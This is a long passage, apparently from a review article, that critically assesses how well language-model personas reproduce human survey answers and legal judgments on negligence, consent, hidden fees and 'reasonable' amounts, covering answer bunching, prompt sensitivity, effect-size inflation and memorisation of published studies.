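Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families. After post-training, the average error in sampling from a stated distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Even the base models all failed on both of the harder target distributions. In a fourth family, OLMo, the error grew at each of three successive stages of post-training. In Qwen, further training on computer code without instructions did not increase the error.

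Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they needed a different prompt with worked examples, which weakens the comparison. To get around this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying fractions, from 0 to 125 percent, of the changes that post-training makes to the base model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The error rose almost steadily with the fraction. This is good evidence that post-training causes the bunching in these models, but they were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

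In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested a model about ten times larger, Llama 3.1 70B, along with versions of it from each stage of an openly documented post-training process. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions as people from twelve countries. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the human standard deviation. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example replies to instructions, the figure was 0.59, while the share of individual answers it got right rose by less than one point. Later stages changed little. Although the base model's answers varied too much, they were closer to the human distributions by Wasserstein distance than those of any other model Ziaei tested.

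The loss of spread was uneven across countries. The base model showed the same spread for five rich Western countries as for the other seven. After the first stage, the model had 0.81 times the human spread for the Western countries and 0.43 times for the rest.

These experiments disagree about which training stage narrows the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests why. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same method narrowed the answers by different amounts depending on the training data, and the largest loss of diversity came at different stages in different model lines. So the evidence that post-training narrows answers is strong for open models, but nobody has isolated which part of it is responsible. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models because they don't have matching base versions to test.

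Newer models don't all behave like GPT-4o. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in only 11 percent of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. But picking random numbers better doesn't necessarily make a model a better substitute for survey respondents. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4's answers had only about a quarter of the human standard deviation.

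Model answers may be especially likely to bunch together on moral questions. When Ziaei asked whether it can be justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" for every person in every country, while the Kenyans in the survey averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei thinks the model had learned the socially desirable answer. Courts might not want a more accurate simulation of views on that question, but questions about fault and consent are also moral ones, and a model trained to give acceptable answers could hide disagreement there too.

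Bunching can also distort treatment effects. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's average answers to two versions of a notice differ by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.2. If a model's answers show the same difference but have a standard deviation of 0.25, *d* is 0.8, which makes a small effect look large.

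*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found errors of this kind in simulations of social science experiments. The average error in *d* was 0.80 for the open model Qwen3.6-35B and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three stronger frontier models. In one experiment, all three gave identical answers within each group. The unadapted models detected more of the effects that people showed than a version trained to imitate human behavior did. But they correctly reported no effect in only two to five of the comparisons where people had shown none, while the trained version did so in 14.

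### Answer order and question wording

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models favored whichever answer was labeled A. With GPT-2, the order of the answers to the question on sex could determine whether the simulated population looked mostly male or mostly female.

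Shuffling the order of the answers removed this bias, but little pattern remained in the responses. When a question has two answers, a model that always picks A chooses each equally often once the order is shuffled. The base models came close to an even split on every question, including whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. The instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4, which matched the census best, was closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

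Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared to best represent whichever groups gave the most evenly divided answers. Some of the resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues had earlier measured between models and, for example, lower-income people may therefore have come from evenly divided answers rather than shared opinions.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared different kinds of prompt changes in four open model families at temperature 0, so that chance had almost no effect on the answers. For each question, they measured the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. On questions about opinions and values, this share was 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction and 0.33 when they changed the order of the options. A model that always chose the same position among four options would score 0.25 if each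 option appeared in that position equally often. Answers to factual questions were somewhat more stable, at 0.94 and 0.49 respectively.

Order may account for less of the error in recent commercial models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas run on GPT-6 Sol missed the Korean public's answers by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the options shuffled. On one housing question, 98.8 percent of the personas put the same policy among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 percent of people. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used Gemini and shuffled the questions instead. The average error fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but every error stayed in the same direction. Shuffling takes little effort and is worth doing, but these results suggest it would leave most of the error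 in place.

Question order matters because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that this influence differs between models and even between post-training releases of the same model. A researcher can avoid this influence by asking each question in a separate session, but one simulated person's answers may then be inconsistent.

Wording can also produce false preferences when researchers use a model to compare two messages, such as two drafts of a disclosure. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked simulated shoppers to react to fifty paraphrases of a statement about buying sneakers. They split the paraphrases into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set to the other. Since both sets described the same product, a standard test at the 5 percent level should have found a preference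 about 5 percent of the time. In some configurations, it found a preference more than 80 percent of the time.

Because a single model produces every persona's answers, wording that makes one persona more favorable often does the same to the others. Standard tests treat the personas as independent, so a wording effect shared by a thousand personas can look like independent agreement.

Helm and Priebe's solution is to count wordings instead of personas. For each pair of wordings, they average the difference between the messages over all personas. They then randomly reverse the signs of these averages many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a total. With five pairs there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. An expert needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Results also depend on the model.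 When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, even models from the same family differed on which product the shoppers preferred.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The simplest remedy is to ask the model what share of people would give each answer, which halved the error on the Pew questions. However, this method doesn't simulate individual respondents, so it can't show which answers tend to come from the same person.

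For studies that need individual respondents, Jang and colleagues used the sensitivity to wording to make the answers more varied. They randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt from call to call. This reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which shows that the added variation wasn't just noise. In a smaller test, raising the temperature to 1.5 had only about 15 percent as much effect.

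### Converting free text into ratings

Simulated respondents may also do better if they answer in words. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys, with 9,300 human responses, in which Americans rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. People mostly chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o personas mostly chose 3 when asked for a number.

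Maier and colleagues then had each persona write a short statement about whether it would buy the product. Software converted the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating. It then spread the answer over the five ratings, giving more weight to those whose reference statements were more similar to the persona's. The match with the human ratings, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, rose from 0.26 to 0.88. The correlation between the products' average simulated and human ratings rose from 80 to 90 percent of the highest value the noise in the human data allowed.

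Some of the regained spread comes from converting statements into ratings, because a single statement is divided among several ratings, such as 3 and 4. The spread doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated shoppers disagreed more.

A close match to the distribution of human ratings is weak evidence that a model can tell products apart. Without any demographic traits in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched that distribution even better, at 0.91, and got the average rating right, but its ability to rank the products fell from 92 to 50 percent of the attainable correlation. Nearly all the products averaged close to 4, so a model could match the distribution by rating every product around 4.

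Some of the team work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, and the rest work for the consultancy PyMC Labs. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a separate test of the conversion method, found that natural-sounding reference statements improved accuracy by 29 percentage points over formal ones. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could therefore get different results by choosing different reference statements.

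### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Ziaei fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on answers to 15 World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others. The share of individual answers it predicted correctly rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human figure. For Nigeria, it fell to 0.11.

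Measuring accuracy by how often a model matches individual people rewards bunching. If people with the same profile split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer is right 60 percent of the time. A model that answers at random in the same 60 to 40 proportion is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model for each answer according to how common that answer was among people in the same country. Giving the most common answer every time still earned the highest reward, and the spread fell to 0.21.

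Other fine-tuning has done better. Ziaei cites work by Kolluri and coauthors, who trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On new studies, their strongest model came 26 percent closer to human answers than before training. Chiron, the trained model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, had an average distribution error of 0.076 on experiments outside its training data, compared with 0.125 for the best of the four unadapted models. Both results come from social science experiments, so a court would still need to know whether the improvement carries over to contract terms or product labels.

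### Predicting new answers from old ones

A researcher can also put a person's earlier answers in the prompt without changing the model. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models people's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 other answers. Both sets of questions came from the same survey, despite the paper's title.

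The best language model predicted 52 percent of the answers exactly. A simple statistical model that used only demographic traits predicted 47 percent, the same as always guessing the most common answer. A random forest, a conventional prediction method, reached 58 percent using the same earlier answers as the language model, but it had also trained on data from about 960 people in the survey. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the language models averaged 23 percent, compared with 56 percent for the random forest.

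So earlier answers were more useful than traits, which gives reason to doubt personas built from age and education alone. But the method still requires human data. Researchers have to survey the people first, and Ku and colleagues also told the models how the population as a whole had answered.

### Samples that reproduce themselves

In the plant-based meat study by Jahn and coauthors, summarized on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, the repeatability of a simulated sample depended heavily on how the respondents were generated. When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, an average of 59 percent of the consistency checks between weekly waves passed. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75 percent. A two-stage procedure, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86 percent, close to the 87 percent for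 real people.

Agreement with the human answers improved much less and stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. Bunching may partly explain this, because a model that gives the same answer in every session is perfectly consistent whether or not that answer matches the human ones.

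## Repeating randomized experiments on negligence, consent and contracts

A model's ratings may cluster around the wrong value but still shift in the right direction when the facts change. Researchers test this by repeating randomized experiments with models in place of people and comparing the simulated treatment effects with the human ones.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Some of the first simulated experiments repeated famous experiments on people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had language models play the participants in four of them. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. Another was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. The models reproduced the established findings in three of the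 four. But many textbooks and websites describe Milgram's results, so a model could have learned them without learning anything general about obedience.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a much larger and less famous collection of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would answer each version of an experiment, and the researchers calculated the differences between versions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equaled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Accuracy also stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026, according to Bickley,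 a researcher at Queensland University of Technology.

A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three changes to a warning label raise the share of people who understand it by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is twice the real effect. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) lists the *Nature* study among those in which models overstated effect sizes.

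Models also have more trouble reproducing interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study in which Cui and coauthors repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76 percent of the effects of single factors but only 47 percent of the interactions. Negligence cases may well involve interactions. For example, jurors might excuse a company for skipping an expensive precaution only if its competitors skip it too.

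Field experiments measure what people do in everyday settings rather than how they answer a survey. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had models predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with about 78 percent accuracy.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether digital twins do better than ordinary personas, even though they contain far more information about each person. One project built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions, but the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people themselves. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared 164 of their answers and choices with those of their twins. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations.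 The researchers calculated that surveying about ten people would give a similarly accurate average.

The twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas built from demographic traits alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found that twins could reproduce average effects but did little to identify which individuals differed from the average. Twins can match the average effect without matching individuals because shuffling their answers among people who saw the same version of a scenario would leave the treatment effect unchanged. Such mismatches wouldn't matter to a court interested in the public as a whole. But if the case depended on how teenagers saw an advertisement, the court would need to know that the twins' reactions were matched to the right people.

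### How Arbel adapted the method to law

Arbel repeated randomized experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Arbel calls the method a silicon randomized controlled trial because each fresh session counts as an experimental subject. The main test is whether effects in the models have the same direction as in people, rather than the same size, since a rating of 6 may not mean the same thing to a model and a person.

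Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the personas that see each version, but it doesn't make a hundred sessions equivalent to a hundred different people. In the negligence study, the effect of a precaution being common had a *p*-value below 10<sup>−200</sup>. This means only that these models' answers would almost certainly shift again if someone repeated the experiment with the same prompts.

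### Negligence

Economic theories of negligence often use the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the resulting loss. Courts also consider what other people usually do, but they have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

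*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) tested which of these considerations influences ordinary people. In the first experiment, 99 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, acted as jurors in four invented cases. In one, a man was burned in a road accident that a transport company could have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides. Participants read that either 10 or 90 percent of those in the company's position would have bought the trucks. They also read that the trucks were expected to save society $50,000 and would cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the older ones. Each participant saw all four combinations of commonness and cost, each in a different case.

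Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two into one score. A verdict of negligent scored 11 plus the confidence rating, and a verdict of not negligent scored 10 minus the confidence rating. Scores could range from 0 (certain that the company was not negligent) to 21 (certain that it was).

Arbel gave the same cases to 99 personas on each of seven models, with a separate session for each case.

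| Change in the negligence rating | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution common rather than rare | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Precaution worth its cost rather than too expensive | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.41 |

Both effects had the same direction in the models as in people, and six of the seven models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, reacted more to commonness than to cost. But the models' reaction to commonness was nearly twice as large as people's, and their reaction to cost was about four times as large. The effect of commonness was 4.5 times the effect of cost in people and 2.2 times in the models.

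People judged four cases in a row and could compare them, while the models started afresh each time, so people's first verdicts are a better match. When Jaeger analyzed those alone, the effect of commonness rose to 6.0 points, still well below the models' 9.71. Across Jaeger's four experiments, which used somewhat different cases, the difference between the 10 and 90 percent versions ranged from 3.0 to 6.9 points, so the models' effect was larger than every human estimate.

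Bunching could explain part of this, because the rating jumps when the verdict changes. At a confidence of 7, the rating is 3 for a verdict of not negligent and 18 for negligent. Among people, the share who found the company negligent rose from 49 to 77 percent when the precaution was common. If nearly all of a model's sessions reach the same verdict, a change in the facts can reverse most of them and shift the average rating much more than it does among people.

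Arbel offers two explanations for the models' reaction to cost. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or people may also care slightly about cost, but Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect it. Arbel suggests settling the question with a larger human study.

Jaeger's second experiment casts doubt on the idea that the study was too small. It had 111 participants and a far wider cost gap, with the precaution costing either one ninth or nine times the expected harm. The average rating was 13.5 when the precaution was worth its cost and 13.7 when it was not, a tiny difference in the wrong direction. Jaeger's test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.1 points for this effect. Arbel calculates an interval of −0.35 to 2.56 for the first experiment. The models' effect of 4.41 points is far above both intervals, so the small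 human sample probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

How common a precaution is and how much it costs also don't fully explain people's judgments. In the first experiment, 42 percent of participants found the defendant negligent even when few others would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it was worth. Jaeger suggests that some of them may have been applying a standard closer to strict liability, under which someone who causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. An experiment that only measures reactions to those two factors won't show whether simulated jurors share that view.

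### Consent after a lie

The second human study comes from *Commonsense Consent* (2020) by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. As Arbel describes it, a customer makes a purchase to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, calling it a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says that the purchase will earn points. Participants rated how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far they agreed that the customer had consented, both from 1 to 7.

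Arbel put the scenario to 202 personas on each of the eight models and reports these averages:

| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer but undermined consent less. The models showed the same pattern. This is more impressive than the negligence result, because a simple guess would be that a lie undermines consent more when it matters more.

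Seven of the eight models matched the human direction on each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on consent, and GPT-5 Chat was the exception on how much the lie mattered. If each model had an even chance of matching, the probability of at least seven matches would be 9/256, the *p*-value of 0.035 that Arbel reports. That calculation assumes the models are independent. If developers trained them on much of the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among eight independent tests would be.

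The effect sizes matched poorly, with consent differing between the two versions by 1.04 points for people and 0.35 for the models. The average ratings were even further apart. For the lie about the points, people averaged 4.72, which is above the middle of the scale, so they leaned toward finding consent. The models averaged 2.42, close to the bottom. A judge who asked whether this customer had consented would get opposite answers from the two samples, even though the models passed Arbel's test.

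Arbel speculates that post-training made the models reluctant to find consent where someone had been deceived. This would fit with Ziaei's finding that GPT-4o gave the socially acceptable answer about domestic violence for every person it simulated. Arbel recommends testing a base model and its post-trained version on the same scenario, which would help show whether post-training is responsible.

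Arbel also argues that the models must have learned this pattern from ordinary people, because under legal doctrine a lie about something important undoes consent. But the law makes a similar distinction. Arbel's footnotes cite the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that consent is ineffective when a lie concerns the essential character of what someone agreed to. Under the Restatement of Contracts, a material lie makes a contract voidable, which means the deceived person can cancel it. A model that had learned these rules might also treat a lie about the product as worse for consent than a lie about the points. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models learned the distinction from everyday speech or from legal texts.

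### A hidden fee

In the third study, which Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers published in 2020, a consumer hears from the seller and reads in a flyer that there is no fee, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 each time the consumer's payment is processed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court would be to enforce it.

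Arbel didn't vary the facts in this study, so it measures the level of the ratings rather than a treatment effect. All eight models rated enforcement highest, followed by consent and then fairness. Lay people's ratings had the same order, which suggests that the models' answers reflect that people can expect a court to enforce a term they consider unfair. But the legal professionals in the human study also gave ratings in that order, so the order can't show whether a model's answers are closer to a consumer's or a lawyer's.

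To investigate this, Arbel treated each group's three average ratings as the coordinates of a point and calculated how far each model's point was from the other two. The distance between a model *m* and a human group *h* is

*d* = √[(*c<sub>m</sub>* − *c<sub>h</sub>*)² + (*f<sub>m</sub>* − *f<sub>h</sub>*)² + (*e<sub>m</sub>* − *e<sub>h</sub>*)²]

where *c*, *f* and *e* are the average ratings for consent, fairness and enforcement. Five of the eight models were closer to the lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the professionals. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be closer to lay people 36 percent of the time. Arbel reports this *p*-value of 0.36 but still concludes that the models talk more like consumers than law graduates. The test provides little support for that conclusion.

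The separate ratings are mixed. The models' average for enforcement didn't differ significantly from that of lay people, while their average for consent fell about midway between those of the two human groups. The models rated the fee as significantly less fair than lay people did. Arbel also points out that 23 of the 24 averages, one for each model and question, fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. That is a loose test, because if the standard deviation were 1.5, a model's average could differ from the lay average by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and still pass.

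Arbel's account of the human sample is also inconsistent. The main text says the professionals came from Harvard and Yale law schools. A footnote describes the original survey as covering 56 lay people and 92 clerks in California courts, then says that "our replication study" had 423 participants, including 43 lawyers. These could be different surveys. Court clerks may judge a contract differently from graduates of elite law schools, which would change which models' answers counted as lawyer-like. If the lay average came from only 56 people, it would be fairly imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points on each question, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5.

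### What the personas changed

Arbel ran every study with and without persona prompts. In the negligence study, personas reduced the effect of cost from 6.75 to 4.41 points, closer to the human result, but increased the effect of commonness from 8.50 to 9.71, further from it.

In the consent study, personas made the models less extreme about how much the lie about the points mattered. The share of ratings at the maximum of 7 was about 42 percent with personas and about 73 percent without. But personas did not fix the low consent ratings. In the fee study, personas moved the models' averages closer to those of lay people on all three questions, by about a third of a point on consent and fairness. Six of the eight models moved closer to lay people overall.

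Arbel acknowledges that the personas may simply have added random variation to the prompts, rather than making the models think like the people described. Jang and colleagues found that randomly changing the wording and order of survey questions brought simulated answers closer to the public's. Researchers could check this explanation by giving the models equally long prompts with irrelevant details and seeing whether the ratings improved as much.

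The best model also changed from study to study. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence, with effects of 7.42 points for commonness and 1.69 for cost, but it was one of the three models closer to professionals on the hidden fee. In the consent study, the model that best matched the two human shifts was Grok-4-Fast with personas and GPT-5 Chat without them. A court couldn't safely choose a model for a contract dispute just because it had done well on negligence. An expert who tried all eight models with and without personas would have sixteen sets of results and could show the court only the most favorable one. Arbel therefore recommends testing each combination of model and persona prompt in the legal area where someone wants to use it.

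### Matching direction without matching size

A match in direction is more useful when the direction was hard to guess. Most lawyers could predict without a simulation that jurors are harsher on a company when 90 percent of others would have taken the precaution. The consent study is a better test in this respect, but it provides only one surprising result.

A match in direction also means little when a factor has no effect on people. Cost had no detectable effect in either of Jaeger's experiments, yet it strongly affected the models' answers. A lawyer relying on the models would conclude that jurors care how cheap a precaution was, and might spend time at trial proving its cost when that makes no difference to them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* reports similar results, with models without special training often predicting effects where people had shown none.

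Arbel suggests that a plaintiff's lawyer could use the models to find out whether to emphasize the low cost of a precaution or the fact that most others take it. In the negligence study, the models would have given the right answer, since they reacted more to commonness. But that comparison depends on the size of the effects as well as their direction, and on how much each fact changes. Commonness changed a lot, from 10 to 90 percent, while the cost of the trucks only went from half to one and a half times the expected savings.

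Jaeger recognized this problem and widened the cost gap in the second experiment, where people still reacted only to commonness. Arbel repeated only the first experiment. Since the models did react to cost, a wider gap might have made cost affect their judgments more than commonness did, and their ranking would then no longer match the human one. Running the second experiment on the same models would be an inexpensive way to test this.

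The size of an effect can matter even when a lawyer is interested in only one fact. In Jaeger's first experiment, jurors were almost evenly divided when the precaution was rare, and about three quarters found negligence when it was common. A simulation that exaggerated this shift might predict that nearly every juror would side with the plaintiff, which could lead the defendant to settle for more than necessary.

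Arbel accepts that current models can't provide precise figures and says that anyone using them should treat their answers as a starting point. Arbel also argues that in many cases the alternative is a judge's unaided intuition. But none of the three studies measured how well judges would have predicted the human answers, so they can't show that the models would do better.

### Memory of the published studies

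All three human studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, well before the release of the models that Arbel tested. Jaeger's article includes the full text of the cases in an appendix. The models' training data may therefore have included both the scenarios and the results.

Arbel recognizes this risk and tries to reduce it by using separate sessions and comparing ratings between versions. But a model can still draw on the published result from its training data in a fresh session. Similarly, two people who had read Jaeger's article could each see one version, in separate rooms, and still give ratings that differed in the way the article describes. The statement that 90 percent of companies would have bought the trucks might be enough to remind them of the article.

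The mismatch in size is some evidence against exact recall, since a model that remembered Jaeger's averages could have repeated them. But a model might remember only the general finding that people care more about common practice than cost. Such a model would probably get the ranking right and the sizes wrong, as most of the models did. Still, a model that remembered Jaeger's conclusion should have reacted very little to cost, so the strong reaction suggests that recall of the article doesn't fully explain the negligence results. The consent study provides no similar evidence, because a model that remembered Sommers's surprising finding in general terms could have produced the pattern that Arbel observed.

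Arbel also replies that a model repeating legal textbooks would have put cost ahead of common practice. This reasonably answers the concern that the models had memorized doctrine, but not the concern that they had memorized these particular articles, whose main point is that ordinary people depart from doctrine. Arbel concedes that the experiments can't completely rule out leaked results or, given how many models were tested, chance.

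The unpublished experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' collection are better evidence that models can predict effects they haven't read about, but they don't show whether recall contributed to the legal results. Changing the camera to a guitar wouldn't rule out recall either, because a model that remembered the general finding could apply it to the new product. To test this, researchers would need to choose a legal question that no published study had answered, record the models' predictions, and only then survey people, as Bafna and colleagues did with their questions about life in Baltimore.

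## Comparing people and models on what amount is reasonable

Many legal disputes depend on an amount, such as how much notice a landlord must give or how late a builder may finish. Arbel's experiments mostly tested whether new facts changed people's and models' answers in the same direction, but Arbel concedes that policymakers would probably rely on the levels of a model's answers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared the levels of people's and models' answers, using questions that a legal scholar had written to find out what people mean by "reasonable".

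### The average, the ideal and the reasonable

Legal theorists disagree about whether the reasonable amount of something is what people typically do or what they ought to do. A standard based on the average would make a careless habit acceptable once enough people had it, but nearly everyone would fail to meet an ideal standard. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested which standard ordinary people apply.

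In the experiment closest to legal practice, 217 people recruited through Mechanical Turk estimated thirteen quantities. One group gave the average amount, another the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. The fourth group gave the legally reasonable amount, after reading how jurors compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. These are some of the mean answers:

| Quantity | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
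|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks a building project runs late | 13.6 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Interest rate for a loan | 9.2% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Hours of notice from a landlord | 28.1 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 54% | 58% | 32% |

The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen quantities. If it had been equally likely to fall below, between or above them, that would happen about once in 4,700 experiments. Tobia concluded that people's idea of the reasonable combines the usual and the good. Each group had only about 54 members, so individual estimates are imprecise, and the three-hour gap between average and reasonable notice could be noise. The pollution question is one of the two exceptions, perhaps because people read it as a request for a forecast.

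A model that had learned only what people usually do would tend to misjudge the reasonable amount in a predictable direction, as would one that had learned only what they admire.

### How the study worked

Patel and colleagues reused Tobia's thirteen questions and added twelve, on subjects such as police stops, immigration detention and data breaches. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About half gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. Participants took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds, or about 16 seconds per question.

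The researchers then asked 26 models from six developers the questions about reasonable amounts. Each model answered every question up to twenty times at temperature 1, without persona prompts, which produced up to 520 answers per question. The models received the same instructions as the people, plus an instruction to return only a number, with no reasoning.

Patel and colleagues asked people for ideal amounts to see whether the models' errors leaned toward the ideal. They charted those answers but reported no analysis of them, and they didn't ask anyone for the average. The study therefore can't show whether models place the reasonable amount where Tobia's participants did.

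Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of 36 everyday quantities, and separately for the first number that came to mind. In 24 cases, that first number was on the ideal side of the average. But for 25 of the 36 quantities, the first number averaged between 2 and 4, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. Answering "about 3" to almost every question will often give a number on the ideal side, because the ideal number of lies or rate of bullying is zero. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 the weekly hours that a hundred people spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing", with a grade for each. The model's answers shifted toward the hours with better grades. This is better evidence of a pull toward the ideal, but neither experiment included a question about what amount is reasonable.

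### Three tests of the answers

Patel and colleagues compared people and models in three ways on every question.

The Brown–Forsythe test compares the spread of people's and models' answers, using the average distance of each group's answers from that group's median. When asked what share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, half of the people answered within 5 percentage points of their median, while half of the models' answers were within 2 points of theirs.

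The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every possible amount, it calculates the share of each group that gave that amount or less, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. This gap was 75 percentage points for the hourly fee that a charity should pay its lawyers. At the fee where the gap was largest, most people gave that amount or less, while most of the models' answers were higher.

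The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is larger than a randomly chosen person's, counting a tie as half. A result of 0.5 means neither group tends to answer higher. The result was 0.94 for the question of how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal.

After a correction for testing 25 questions at once, human and model answers differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in overall distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. They differed in all three ways on 16 questions. These counts overstate the strength of the evidence because twenty runs of one model are not independent respondents, so the sizes of the differences are more informative.

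Patel and colleagues emphasize that the largest gap between cumulative shares reached 50 points on only four questions, but it was 49 points on two more and at least 40 on eleven. Two samples of people of these sizes, drawn from the same population, would usually differ by less than about 11 points. The gap was that small on only one question, which asked how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone reports them (8 points).

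### Twenty-four hours' notice

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance (a speed limit of 45 miles per hour), from standards, which leave it to judgment in the circumstances (reasonable care). Patel and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a standard as a rule. Their clearest example is a question about how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, which models nearly always answered with 24.

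If we treat every model answer as exactly 24, the test results suggest that about 48 percent of people also said 24, about 44 percent said more and about 8 percent said less. The models thus gave the most common human answer but rarely the longer notice that many people wanted.

The figure probably comes from law. California's statute presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice unless there is evidence to the contrary (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Patel and colleagues consider it unlikely that the models' training data contained answers to questions like theirs, but this widely published statute does contain one. If so, a court that asked the models what tenants and landlords think would have received the legislature's view instead.

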